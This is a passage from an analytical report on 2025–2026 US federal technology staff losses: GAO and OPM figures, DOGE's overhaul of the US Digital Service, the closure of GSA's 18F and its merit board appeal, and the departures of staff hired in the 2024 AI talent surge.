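| Department of Energy | 17,607 | 14,955 | 12,431 | −29.4% |
| NASA | 17,999 | 16,869 | 14,267 | −20.7% |
| GSA | 13,391 | 10,346 | 8,467 | −36.8% |

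On December 31 the Energy Department appeared to have lost 15 percent of its staff, and ten days later the figure was 29 percent. NASA's figure rose from 6 percent to 21 percent over the same ten days. A small part of these increases arose because GAO counted only employees in pay status. A science policy bulletin from the American Institute of Physics put NASA's loss at 12 percent. The difference may come from a different reporting month or a later revision of OPM's files.

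These losses include staff of every kind. AIP found that science agencies lost the most staff in administration and in program management and analysis, though together they also lost thousands of engineers, health scientists and physical scientists. Some widely quoted totals are even broader. E&E News' *Trump slashed 95,000 jobs across science agencies* reported a Partnership for Public Service estimate that these agencies had shrunk by nearly 12 percent between September 2024 and December 2025. If 95,000 jobs were nearly 12 percent of the workforce, the agencies started with about 800,000 employees, most of whom cannot have been scientists. *Cuts trigger scientific brain drain as Trump reshapes government* (Bogardus, 2026) reported that the Partnership's figure had passed 117,000 by June 2026. The administration and its supporters say the cuts were needed to reduce wasteful spending.

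In January 2026, the journal *Science* published a more precise measure. Monica Hersher and Jeffrey Mervis used OPM's data to count employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and health fields. In 2025, 10,109 of them left, at about three times the rate in the last year of the Biden administration. That was 14 percent of the government's doctoral scientists and engineers at the end of 2024, according to The Daily Beast's *US Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump*. At 14 research agencies that the journal examined more closely, 11 left for every one hired, and the net loss was 4,224. NIH alone lost more than 1,100.

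The 14 percent departure rate was high for this group by past standards but about the same as the rate for all federal employees that year, so the cuts do not seem to have singled out people with doctorates. As in technology, the unusual part was the lack of hiring. The 14 agencies must have hired only about 420 people with such doctorates, while about 4,650 left.

Minding the Campus' *10,000 PhDs* (2026) argues that the departures are no national emergency, because government policy has produced a surplus of science doctorates for decades. If so, agencies could find new candidates fairly easily once they started hiring. But a new graduate does not know an agency's datasets, instruments or past mistakes. Hersher and Mervis calculated that those who left had a combined 106,636 years of experience, about ten and a half years each. Years of service are a crude measure of expertise, but they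 indicate how long it would take to rebuild the same familiarity with an agency.

GSA, which housed 18F, had the steepest fall in the table, at 37 percent. It reported 12,819 employees at the end of June 2025, only 4 percent fewer than in December, but it had already approved 3,894 deferred resignations, and most of those people were on leave. By January 10, 2026, it had 8,467 employees. GSA recorded 5,180 separations over the year and 232 hires, 223 of them in the first six months. It was among the six agencies that lost the most IT staff, but it also manages federal buildings and purchasing, so its overall fall doesn't show how many of its technologists left.

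### How much probationary dismissals contributed

The mass dismissals of February 2025 were the most visible of the cuts, but according to GAO's figures, deferred resignation accounted for 19 times as many separations as dismissal during probation. The 22 agencies recorded 6,697 dismissals during probation, which is 1.8 percent of all separations.

The figure of 6,697 is far below the 25,406 dismissals that the federal court in California counted for February and March 2025. Reinstatement probably explains most of the gap. Most dismissed employees returned under court orders, and GAO did not count those who then stayed until the end of the year as having left. Those who returned and then took deferred resignation would normally appear only under deferred resignation, because GAO put each person who left in one category. Agencies may also have recorded some dismissals of recent hires under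 other termination codes.

Departures became harder to track in public data in 2025. OPM moved dismissals for performance and misconduct into "other separations", which also includes deaths, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE*. GAO avoided this problem by asking agencies for their own figures.

Even if none of the 25,406 people had returned, they would be less than 7 percent of GAO's total. But the number of separations understates the disruption. APS News (2026), published by the American Physical Society, reports that some employees went through several rounds of dismissal and reinstatement. Others were put on leave after reinstatement and did not return to work for months, in some cases until December. They remained on the payroll during that time while doing no work for their agencies.

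GAO's report on probationary staff covers 11 agencies with health or safety missions. About 19 percent of their probationary employees left in 2025, compared with about 15 percent of all employees. The figure for all employees includes probationary staff. Without them, the rate is about 14 percent, so the difference is closer to five percentage points. It might be even wider if GAO could have excluded people who had finished probation but still held conditional appointments.

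Most of the probationary employees who left had resigned or retired. GAO classed 78.6 percent of their departures as voluntary and 17.8 percent as involuntary, almost the same split as for all employees. GAO could not distinguish new employees from experienced ones who were on probation as new supervisors.

The average for the 11 agencies hides large differences. The Defense Department has more than a third of the employees in the group, and there the two rates were nearly identical, at about 14 percent. At science agencies the gap was much wider:

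| Agency | Probationary staff who left | All staff who left |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 40.0% | 24.3% |
| NOAA | 38.3% | 22.5% |
| Department of Energy | 34.3% | 19.0% |

Recent hires at these agencies were therefore considerably more likely to leave, though they were a minority of those who left. At NIH, for example, they accounted for 1,064 of 4,689 separations. People recruited in the AI talent surge were also recent hires.

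Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, said in January 2026 that a "disproportionate number of young, tech-savvy federal employees" had been pushed out. The share of federal employees under 30 fell from 8.9 to 7.9 percent. DeSilver also found that the share with less than two years of experience fell from 16.2 to 10.3 percent. But both shares would have fallen even without dismissals, because the government hired less than half as many people in 2025 as in 2024 and the existing staff got a year older. The figures also cover all occupations, so they are better evidence for Stier's claim about age than for his claim about technical skill.

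### What job codes miss

No job series identifies people who work on AI. Congress told OPM to create one or update an existing series, and to estimate how many AI employees each agency had, according to Hinton's memo to agencies, *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*. OPM decided against a single series because it thought agencies' needs were too varied. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024) reported that key parts of the work were overdue by early 2024.

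It makes sense not to treat AI as an occupation, because people in many different jobs use AI skills. NSF (2024) defined the federal AI workforce as everyone who has or uses AI skills at work, whatever their job title or degree. That includes an economist who builds a model to detect fraud, but may exclude a network administrator in the largest technology job series. NSF had to use job series as a proxy and estimate the share of people in each who needed AI skills. No such estimate exists for the people who left in 2025.

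Reviewers can count AI staff directly when they examine a single agency. GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). The agency had 126 AI projects in use at the time. The government-wide figures do not separate those 63 people from the thousands of others who left the Treasury.

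The published technology totals also count every person equally. A chief information security officer and a help desk trainee each count as one departure, although replacing the officer would take far longer. MeriTalk reported that the Health and Human Services layoffs removed many senior cybersecurity and IT leaders, which makes that department's 150 layoffs more serious than 150 layoffs of typical staff.

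Contractors do much of the government's technical work but do not appear in OPM's data. Hiring ten contractors to replace departing engineers, or losing ten by canceling a contract, would not change an agency's headcount. Other records do not fill the gap. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025) found that most agencies lacked good information on the size and cost of their cyber workforce, which includes contractors.

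OPM also withholds many details. Nearly half of the records for December 2025 lack a job location or pay, so DeSilver dropped both from the analysis. APS News could not determine how many probationary physical scientists the government had in 2025 because of redactions, but the visible records suggested a sharp fall.

Headcounts for most of 2025 overstated how many people were working. OPM wrote in its notes to an earlier data release that employees on leave pending resignation, retirement or release "are identified as current employees" (OPM). By the end of June 2025, agencies had approved 143,904 deferred resignations, but only 593 of those employees had formally left, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). Some later changed their minds, and agencies canceled some approvals to avoid critical vacancies, so about 129,000 eventually left through the program. An agency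 could therefore have lost a technical team in the spring and still have reported its members as staff until the end of September.

The database excludes the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies, which employ many of the government's mathematicians and security specialists. It also excludes most of the Executive Office of the President, so it is unlikely to give a usable count of departures from the renamed USDS.

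## Emails, resignations and appeals: the US Digital Service and 18F

The personnel data contain little information about USDS and little more about 18F, whose staff were less than 2 percent of the people who left GSA in 2025. Most public information about how the two teams broke up comes from an executive order, emails that employees passed to reporters, interviews with people who left, and a legal appeal.

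### What order 14158 changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 20, 2025. The order renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, keeping the initials USDS, and gave it an administrator who reports to the White House chief of staff. Until then, USDS had been part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The order also created the US DOGE Service Temporary Organization within USDS, under the same administrator, to pursue an "18-month DOGE agenda" and close on July 4, 2026. USDS itself had no end date, so it could continue after the temporary organization closed.

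The order also required every agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. Agencies had to give USDS "full and prompt access" to all their unclassified records, software and IT systems, and the order set aside earlier executive orders and regulations that might have blocked that access. The order's stated purpose was to modernize federal software, and it did not mention layoffs. The Congressional Research Service noted in early February that the order left open whether USDS's existing projects would continue and whether its employees would keep their jobs.

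The new reporting line affected public access to USDS records. As part of OMB, USDS had been subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request an agency's documents. On March 6, 2025, DOGE refused a request from the watchdog group CREW, arguing that an office reporting to the chief of staff comes under the Presidential Records Act instead. That law keeps White House papers closed until after a president leaves office. Scripps News' *Inside DOGE's 'hostile takeover' of the US Digital Service* reports that a federal judge ordered DOGE to comply with such requests, and that government lawyers replied that they would have to build a records operation from scratch and acknowledged that more than 100,000 documents might be involved. Without those documents, accounts of USDS in 2025 rely heavily on its former employees.

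### Interviews, dismissals and a joint resignation

Just after the inauguration, every USDS employee received an email from an unfamiliar address telling them to book a 15-minute interview for the following day. Some thought it was a phishing attack. Employees told Scripps News that two or three DOGE staff, mostly men in their twenties, conducted each interview and would not give their last names. They asked people what made them exceptional and which colleagues were not worth keeping. One employee asked whether the interviewer had a security clearance and was told that this was "a one-way interview".

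Itir Cole, who worked on disease-tracking software, thought the interviewers wanted to learn about "political ideology and loyalty". Staff at 18F later described very similar meetings on and after January 29, again with interviewers who withheld their full names. Since the two groups worked for different employers, their accounts of the interviews are probably accurate. The purpose of the interviews is less certain, because new managers who planned to cut staff and had little time might have asked about achievements and weak colleagues without intending a political test.

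The following week, managers told staff at a meeting that "the agency you joined no longer exists" (Goldman, 2025, *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency*). At another meeting, employees asked a DOGE human resources representative about future recruitment. One employee recalled that the representative only wanted to encourage people to take deferred resignation. The acting administrator, Ted Carstensen, left on February 6, and for almost three weeks employees did not know who ran their office. On February 25 the White House named Amy Gleason, a health technology executive who had previously worked at USDS. In court, the government maintained that Elon Musk only advised the president and had no authority over USDS.

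On Friday, February 14, USDS employees began receiving an unsigned dismissal email. It cited "restructuring and changes to USDS's mission" and told them USDS "no longer has a need for your services", as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Dozens of employees at U.S. DOGE Service dismissed*. Unlike the letters other agencies were sending their probationary staff that week, the email did not cite poor performance. One recipient knew of 29 people who had been dismissed, and another publicly estimated about 50. The White House gave no number. A spokesman said that Trump had a mandate to "uproot waste, fraud, and abuse" and that doing so was hard in a "broken system".

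On February 25, 21 of the remaining staff resigned together, saying they would not use their technical skills to "dismantle critical public services". They included Anne Marshall, USDS's director of data science and engineering, who had spent 13 years at Amazon, and Naveen Eluthesen, a former Amazon and Twitter engineer who had worked on access to health insurance and food stamps. Cole resigned the same week, writing that nearly all of her team had lost their jobs and been locked out of their computers before they could hand over their work. Other projects that lost people included child tax credit payments and websites for veterans' health care.

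Most of the people who criticized DOGE under their own names had already resigned, and several had private-sector careers to return to. Those whom DOGE had dismissed, or who still worked there, usually asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The reporting includes almost nobody who welcomed the change, or who disliked it but quietly kept working. The seven current and former employees who agreed to speak to Scripps News equaled less than 5 percent of the January staff.

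These witnesses are most reliable about what they saw themselves, such as the questions in an interview or the day a project stopped, and less reliable about why DOGE acted as it did. Several said they were cautiously optimistic at first, because DOGE also wanted to bring private-sector technologists into government. That makes it less likely that they opposed DOGE from the start, though people may remember themselves as more open-minded than they were.

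### How many people USDS lost

Published figures for the size of USDS in 2024 and early 2025 range from 65 to 230. The wiki page *US federal agencies targeted by DOGE*, the weakest of the sources, gives both the lowest and highest figures. One of the office's directors gave the most recent figure to FedScoop in April 2026.

| Date | Staff | People covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 230 | All employees | *US federal agencies targeted by DOGE* |
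| 2024 | about 220 | All personnel | Congressional Research Service |
| Late 2024 | over 200 | All employees | Nextgov/FCW |
| January 20, 2025 | over 160 | All employees, by insiders' estimate | Scripps News |
| February 2025, before the joint resignation | 65 | Probably only staff from the old USDS | *US federal agencies targeted by DOGE* |
| March 14, 2025 | 79 | "Dedicated employees", possibly with new DOGE hires | Scripps News |
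| April 2026 | about 90 | All employees | FedScoop |

USDS shrank from more than 200 staff to about 160 before DOGE dismissed anyone. Staff served fixed terms, so some would have been leaving anyway, and others may have left because the administration was changing. Anyone who measures DOGE's effect by comparing the 2024 figures with those for March 2025 therefore includes about 40 to 70 departures that happened before it took over.

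Most of the staffing figures from January 20 on are consistent with each other. About 50 dismissals would have reduced a staff of 160 to 110, which matches Goldman's report that a third of the staff lost their jobs on February 14. The 21 resignations would have left about 90 people, and about ten more departures would bring the total to 79.

The figure of 65 is harder to reconcile with the later count by Scripps News. The wiki page describes the people who resigned in protest as a third of those remaining, and 21 is about a third of 65. That would leave 44 people, far fewer than the 79 Scripps News counted less than three weeks later. Most likely, the 65 were old USDS staff and the 79 included people hired by DOGE, since both groups now worked for the same office. Or the 65 may have left out old staff on assignment at other agencies. Depending on which is right, USDS lost between half and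 nearly three quarters of its January staff in eight weeks.

GAO counted a different group, identifying 206 DOGE personnel who had held positions in the Executive Office of the President, including volunteers and people on loan from other agencies. At least 128 of them had left those positions by January 31, 2026. The 206 figure includes everyone who held a position at any time, so it cannot be compared with the number employed on a given day. GAO also asked for the training records and financial disclosures of DOGE personnel, but the Executive Office did not respond.

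### USDS and DOGE after Musk

Musk left the government in May 2025. In June, OMB director Russell Vought told a House committee that he wanted DOGE to be "far more institutionalized" at the agencies, where many of its people already worked "almost as in-house consultants", according to Michigan Public (2025). By November the central organization seems to have faded away. OPM director Scott Kupor told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist", then explained that it might lack central leadership but its principles were "alive and well" (Fortune, 2025). Two federal employees told Fortune that DOGE was still active.

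DOGE's temporary organization reached its end date on July 4, 2026. DOGE announced in a farewell post that its "formal mission" had ended, according to Fox Business' *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (2026). A few days earlier, Vought had told Congress that the administration planned no closing report. DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion, about a tenth of its original $2 trillion goal, but the receipts it published do not fully support the figure. Scripps News had found that DOGE's early lists counted some savings two or three times. The White House maintained that Trump had made significant progress in making the government more efficient.

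The Partnership for Public Service estimates that the administration's cuts, including DOGE's, cost more than $165 billion. This includes severance, legal expenses, rehiring and the economic benefits it expected from canceled grants. Those benefits are especially uncertain, so subtracting the estimate from a total for savings would not give a meaningful net saving.

Nearly two dozen people whom DOGE had hired or vetted were still in government in July 2026, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026). One was the Pentagon's chief data officer, and several had moved to the National Design Studio, a newer White House team that redesigns government websites. The number may be higher, because DOGE never published a list of its members.

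DOGE's closure did not end the lawsuits against it. In a case about access to Social Security data, the government argued that the case should be dismissed because DOGE would soon cease to exist. Judge Ellen Hollander rejected that argument on June 26, comparing DOGE to a company that goes out of business and remains responsible for what it did.

USDS survived, and by July 2025 it was recruiting again to replace people it had dismissed or who had quit, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The U.S. DOGE Service is still hiring* (2025). The director who spoke to FedScoop expected to have nearly 100 staff within a month or two and said many had arrived only in the past few months. In May 2026 Gleason listed the office's priorities as faster purchasing, replacing old systems, adopting AI and improving services to citizens, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOGE Service Eyes Faster Procurement, AI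 to Modernize Government* (2026).

Bogardus and Waldman (2026) reported in *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* that Gleason also said USDS was "largely continuing that same mission" as before 2025. The administration requested $35 million for the office in its 2026 budget proposal. By these accounts, USDS had returned to something close to its old purpose with fewer than half as many staff as in 2024, many of them new.

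### How 18F worked and what it charged

18F billed its client agencies by the hour. Its designers and engineers tested early versions of a service with its intended users and revised it repeatedly, so that an agency could find a bad idea before paying for the finished system. The team published its code for others to reuse.

When several clients had the same problem, 18F built a shared tool. One such problem was complying with federal rules on accessibility, security and privacy, which Eaves and Hartley say could push the cost of even a single-page government website to between $3 million and $5 million. 18F created Federalist, a publishing platform that already met the rules, so agencies could put up a site for almost nothing. It also built a tool for comparing contractors' prices across agencies. Eaves and Hartley credit that tool with saving hundreds of millions of dollars, though Hartley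 co-founded 18F and so is not a neutral judge.

By February 2025, 18F charged $250 an hour per person. At that rate, five people working full time for ten weeks would have cost a client $500,000. According to GSA, by its tenth anniversary in March 2024 18F had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies, as well as work for the House of Representatives, the Library of Congress and the Executive Office of the President. The project total measures demand but does not measure quality, and it counts a redesigned website the same as a large new system.

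The main case against 18F concerns its early finances and compliance with rules. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* reports that several audits by GSA's inspector general found that the team had broken federal regulations and GSA's own procedures in its first years. 18F also cost GSA more than it earned in fees, although it was supposed to recover its costs.

In 2023 the inspector general found that agencies had received false assurances about Login.gov, the shared sign-in service they relied on to establish who their users were. The service had never met the federal standard for verifying identities. Federal News Network blames 18F. Eaves and Hartley write that 18F developed Login.gov and then handed it to its parent division at GSA, the Technology Transformation Services, so the responsibility may not have been 18F's alone.

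GSA tried to fix the problems after each critical audit, and Federal News Network judges that 18F had regained some of its clients' trust over about the previous four years. It is unclear whether 18F was covering its costs by 2025, as its former staff claim only that the work "mostly paid for itself". They also say that agencies wanted far more work than the team could take on, and that agreements worth tens of millions of dollars were waiting. If they are right, closing the team reduced GSA's income as well as its salary costs.

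### The closure of 18F

At 1:01 a.m. on Saturday, March 1, 2025, Thomas Shedd emailed the staff of 18F that GSA was abolishing their office. Shedd was a former Tesla engineer who ran the Technology Transformation Services. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) reported that about 85 people received notices, while two recipients told Nextgov/FCW that there were about 90 (*GSA eliminates 18F*). GSA did not give a number.

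Shedd wrote that GSA had identified 18F as "non-critical". He cited the president's February order on large-scale layoffs and a GSA memo on cutting "non-essential consulting", which GSA defined as work that "merely generates a report, research, coaching or an artifact". 18F coached officials and wrote guides, but it also delivered working software, so the definition covers only part of its work. Shedd did not mention the audits or the unrecovered costs.

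Three news outlets quote the "non-critical" sentence in nearly identical words, so the email is almost certainly genuine. It is good evidence of what managers told staff, when they told them and whose authority they claimed. It is weaker evidence of the real reason for the cuts, because managers with a less defensible reason would probably not have put it in writing.

Former staff give a different explanation in their *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (18F, 2025). On January 26, GSA's acting head closed an employee diversity group and its online discussion channel, and 18F staff objected. On January 31, The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, called 18F one of the most "defiantly left-wing units" in government and published names and pictures of many of its LGBTQ+ employees. Musk shared the article on X early the next morning with the word "Deleted".

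On February 10, Shedd asked for full access to the division's computer systems. Staff refused to support the request because he and the DOGE personnel who also wanted access did not need it for their roles and had not completed the usual vetting. Late that month, managers moved 16 people, 11 of them white men, from 18F to other parts of GSA. GSA then dismissed the rest of 18F's staff.

The motive is harder to prove than the dates and posts. In early February GSA told its managers to cut total spending by half, which would have put any optional team at risk. But Shedd wrote in his email that no other program in his division was affected at that time. More than a week before the dispute over system access, Musk had already written that 18F had been "deleted", so his hostility cannot have been a response to that dispute. The evidence is therefore stronger that he disliked the team's perceived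 politics than that he was punishing whistleblowers.

### The appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board

Five former employees filed the appeal on May 28, 2025, for themselves and about 80 colleagues. They want their jobs back with full back pay. In Mehri & Skalet's *Fired Federal Tech Workers File Appeal with Merit Board* (2025), Richard Condit, one of their lawyers, said he was confident that the board would restore the team once it had reviewed the facts and the law.

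One of their arguments is that GSA had no valid reason for the layoff. An agency must show that it had a legitimate management reason for a layoff, but in its notices GSA told 18F's staff only that it was abolishing their positions. The appeal relies on a 1980 decision, *Losure v. Interstate Commerce Commission*, in which the board said it would not accept a reorganization that "has no substance" and is a pretext for removing people. In a 1984 case, the board rejected the same commission's claim that a shortage of work had caused a layoff, because the commission had been creating jobs in the employee's division at the time. Former 18F staff say that GSA advertised positions much like theirs within about 30 days of the notices. Those advertisements could be their best evidence if the board agrees that the jobs were similar.

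Another argument concerns GSA's decision to draw the layoff's boundary around 18F alone. When former staff asked for the rankings that a layoff normally requires, GSA replied in an unsigned email that it had used "liquidation provisions", under which rank does not count. Because everyone inside the boundary lost their job, a long-serving engineer had no colleague there to displace, and had no claim on a similar job elsewhere at GSA, even in the same division.

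Another argument in the appeal is that the White House, OPM and DOGE made a decision that the law leaves to GSA. Shedd's email gives this some support, since he attributed the closure to "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership". But he was referring to leaders at GSA as well as in the administration, so GSA can cite the email too.

When the staff filed their appeal, the board had one member, too few to vote on petitions for review, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. On March 1, 2026, the former staff, writing as 18F (2026), reported that the appeal was still before the board.

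Later that month, two lawyers who represent federal employees reported in Federal Worker Rights' *MSPB update* (2026) that the board had refused to hear layoff appeals as class actions. It had done so even where employees shared a complaint about missing rankings, which is also one of 18F's complaints. The lawyers knew of no ruling on any of the administration's layoffs, though they could not be certain because the board's case files are not public. A refusal to hear 18F's case as a class action would not necessarily end it. The appellants say their filing paused the deadline for individual appeals, and in another large set of layoff cases a judge grouped employees by the law firm representing them.

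Under a new rule, OPM now hears layoff appeals itself, but only if the agency issued the notice on or after September 2, 2026, according to OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals Frequently Asked Questions*. 18F's case therefore stays with the board. That may help the former staff, who need GSA's internal messages to prove their account of GSA's motives. Employees who appeal to OPM have no right to demand documents from the agency or to take the decision to court.

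### Direct File

The effects of losing these teams are hard to trace, as the tax-filing service Direct File shows. It let people with fairly simple finances file a federal return on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) website without paying a tax preparation company. Federal News Network credits 18F with helping the IRS build it, while a former USDS employee told Scripps News that "the initial team was all USDS people". They may be describing different stages of the work. USDS deliberately let agencies take the credit for its projects, so the public record probably understates its part in them, including Direct File.

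Direct File opened in 12 states in 2024. The IRS put the cost of that first season, including building the software, at about $25 million and counted about 140,000 accepted returns, or less than $180 each. In 2025 the service reached 25 states and people filed nearly 300,000 returns. That was still a tiny share of American taxpayers, but the number had doubled in a year, and the cost per return could have fallen as more people used software the government had already paid for.

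Direct File also had political opponents. In one of his posts calling 18F "deleted", on February 3, 2025, Musk was replying to a user who had complained that Direct File "puts the government in charge" of preparing people's taxes. Direct File stayed open for the 2025 filing season even after GSA had closed 18F and most of the old USDS staff had gone. In November 2025 the IRS told the participating states that it would not offer Direct File in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that few people had used it and that private companies could do the job better.

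Neither reason was a shortage of engineers, so the loss of the two teams probably did not end Direct File by itself, though it would make the decision harder to reverse. A later administration could reuse the software, but it would have to find new people to update it for changes in tax law or persuade its builders to return.

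## Individual accounts: staff hired in the 2024 AI talent surge

There is much less evidence about what happened to people hired through the AI talent surge than about the staff of 18F and USDS. The 18F and USDS staff worked closely together, so they could share information, resign together or file a joint appeal. The surge hires worked in more than 15 agencies, and many had never met. Former officials say the new administration pushed most of them out within about three months. More than half had plausibly left, but the evidence for this is thin, and the evidence on how many were dismissed is even weaker.

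### How the surge recruited

The Biden administration directed applicants to a single page on ai.gov and held job fairs called Tech to Gov, where agencies interviewed candidates one to one and sometimes made tentative offers the same day. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force credited the fall 2023 fair, which was not limited to AI jobs, with more than 100 hires. The online fair in October 2024 had over 2,000 registrants and a waiting list of about 3,400, according to OPM (2024). About 30 percent of the AI job announcements used the new direct-hire authority.

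Two fellowship programs also recruited for the surge. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program places senior technologists in agencies as advisers for a year. The US Digital Corps hires people early in their careers for two years and then moves them into permanent federal jobs. GSA ran both programs from its Technology Transformation Services, which housed 18F, but placed the fellows in other agencies.

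The task force's April 2024 report gave these figures for AI and AI-enabling hires:

| Route | Hired by March 31, 2024 | Planned for April to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps | 0 | 52 |
| Agencies' own hiring | more than 150 | no figure |

The surge had hired more than 200 people by the summer of 2024. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reports over 250 hires by October 30. *Time* magazine later reported "more than 200", which is a little low. All these totals count everyone hired, including anyone who had left by January 2025.

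### Where the recruits worked

The Department of Homeland Security modeled its AI Corps on USDS and planned to staff it with 50 people. The department made its first ten hires in June 2024, according to Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024), and the corps had more than 30 members by the end of October. They were to look for ways to use AI against fentanyl trafficking, online child sexual exploitation and cyberattacks, and in air travel and border security.

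Digital Corps fellows worked at Homeland Security, the Internal Revenue Service, the State Department and the National Institutes of Health, among other agencies. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) describes recruits elsewhere who advised on AI investments, studied how AI could speed up permits, and helped write the government's policy on its own use of AI. Bennett's *Time* article, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (2025), describes others who worked on shortening Social Security waiting times, simplifying tax filing and helping veterans track their medical care. Neither Bennett nor the White House gives the projects' results, such as how much waiting times fell, so it is hard to judge what the public lost when the people working on them left.

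### Dismissals at GSA and Homeland Security

On Wednesday, February 12, 2025, supervisors in GSA's technology division began phoning staff to tell them they would lose their jobs. Employees estimated that at least 100 people would be cut, including many Innovation Fellows and Digital Corps fellows, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to cut at least 100 employees, feds inside the agency say* (2025). Everyone affected was on probation or new to a position, and some had worked in government for years but had recently changed jobs. Supervisors had no say in who was cut. Employees did not know what would happen to the work that other agencies were paying GSA to do.

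The best figure for any group of fellows comes from one unnamed person at the Digital Corps, who said 55 of its 70 employees faced termination. FedScoop's *DOGE ‘touch-base’ sessions with GSA staff preceded probationary terminations, source says* reports that fellows first had 15-minute interviews with Thomas Shedd, the division's director, or with DOGE advisers who gave only their first names. Interviewers asked fellows to show their code, and some hesitated because the code belonged to other agencies and the advisers had no government email addresses or identity cards.

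The source believed the interviews influenced some of the dismissals. If so, fellows who protected another agency's code may have hurt their own chances of keeping their jobs. But two employees told Nextgov/FCW they saw no pattern in who was losing their job. GSA said Shedd had started the meetings to learn what technical work the division did and "what they are capable of".

The figure of 70 may cover mainly the newest fellows rather than the whole program. In April 2024 the task force expected the Digital Corps to have 159 active fellows that year, 80 of them new. Both news reports date from February, before courts ordered agencies to reinstate probationary staff, so they do not show whether any of the 55 came back.

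Homeland Security dismissed far fewer people for its size. It dismissed more than 400 in February, according to The Hill's *Trump administration ousts more than 400 DHS employees in ongoing workforce purge*, after the heads of its component agencies identified probationary staff they considered "non-mission critical". The department had about 34,000 probationary employees, so even if everyone dismissed was on probation, only about one in 85 probationary employees lost their job. The AI Corps had hired all its members since June 2024, which made them easy to dismiss. At the department's overall rate, though, the cuts would have removed at most one or two of them. The corps could have lost many more if the department singled it out or if members resigned.

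### Angelica Quirarte's resignation

Bennett names three former officials but no dismissed engineer or data scientist. Only one of the three, Angelica Quirarte, joined the government to work on the surge. She had earlier organized Tech to Gov, a nonprofit effort that recruited hundreds of technologists into federal and state government. The Biden administration hired her in early 2024, and she says she helped bring in about 250 AI experts in less than a year.

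Quirarte had planned to stay under Trump to improve federal hiring and expand AI training for existing staff. She had worked for several administrations in California and considered most of her job nonpolitical. She resigned after 23 days, which would have been around February 12, when GSA was phoning its fellows. She told Bennett that people were "operating out of fear" and that good policy was impossible in those conditions.

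A personnel file would normally record Quirarte's departure as an ordinary resignation. In her own account, she says she had intended to stay, and she explains why she changed her mind and what work she left behind. She knew how to persuade engineers to apply for government jobs and how to get them hired, which a count of computer scientists would not show. The government could still run job fairs after she left, but it had lost someone who had spent years building the network behind them.

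Dismissed staff usually had less time to hand over their work than those who resigned, as happened with Itir Cole's team at USDS. A sudden exit would be especially damaging if a fellow was the only AI specialist in a host agency's office, because the remaining staff might not know how a model had been tested or why the team had rejected an earlier version.

Accounts like these are good evidence of how an agency loses expertise but poor evidence of how often it happens, because reporters looking into dismissals mostly hear from people who were dismissed or resigned in protest. A data scientist who stayed at the Department of Energy, for example, had little to tell them and some reason to keep quiet.

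### Whether most of the recruits were pushed out

Bennett attributes the claim that most recruits "were quickly pushed out" to several former federal officials. The article's only figure is Quirarte's estimate that about 10 percent of the people she helped hire still worked for the federal government in late April 2025, which would be about 25 people. It does not cite a list of recruits or an agency's count. Her estimate deserves some weight because she had recruited them and probably stayed in touch with many. *Trump pushes out Biden’s AI hires* (Baio, 2025), published in The Independent on the evening Bennett's article appeared, makes the same claim with a similar total, so it is probably not separate evidence.

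Quirarte's estimate also includes everyone who had left for any reason. Innovation Fellows serve for a year, so the 21 whom GSA had hired by March 2024 would have finished by the end of March 2025 unless GSA extended their terms. They are about 8 percent of the 250. Other recruits resigned, as Quirarte did. Bennett's article doesn't support the claim in the summary above it that Trump "fired" most of the recruits.

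As a rough estimate, suppose the fellowship programs and USDS hired the 94 AI staff they had planned to by August 2024, then lost people at the rate the Digital Corps source described. About 74 would have left. For more than half of the 250 to have left by late April, about 52 of the 156 people agencies hired directly, whose fate is unknown, would also have had to leave, or one in three. GAO found that about 19 percent of probationary staff at 11 agencies left during the whole of 2025, and 40 percent at the National Institutes of Health, so a loss of one in three by late April would be high but possible.

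The 90 percent figure is harder to believe. Even if every fellow and USDS recruit had left, about 131 of the 156 direct hires would also have had to leave. If most of the AI Corps' more than 30 members had stayed, they would account for nearly all of the roughly 25 people Quirarte thought remained. AI recruits may well have left faster than other new employees, because they could earn more elsewhere and Trump had revoked the order that some of their temporary appointments were meant to carry out. But nothing in the public record shows that they left several times faster.

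OPM's data cannot settle the question because they do not identify who joined through the surge, and the recruits held ordinary job titles. Searching by hiring authority would miss many of them, since most of the job announcements did not use direct hire. It is also hard to tell where fellows worked, because a data scientist at the Internal Revenue Service could be on GSA's payroll. A reliable count would require matching the names behind the 2024 totals against later personnel files. Agencies could do this privately, since they supplied the totals.

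### The April 2025 memos on AI staff

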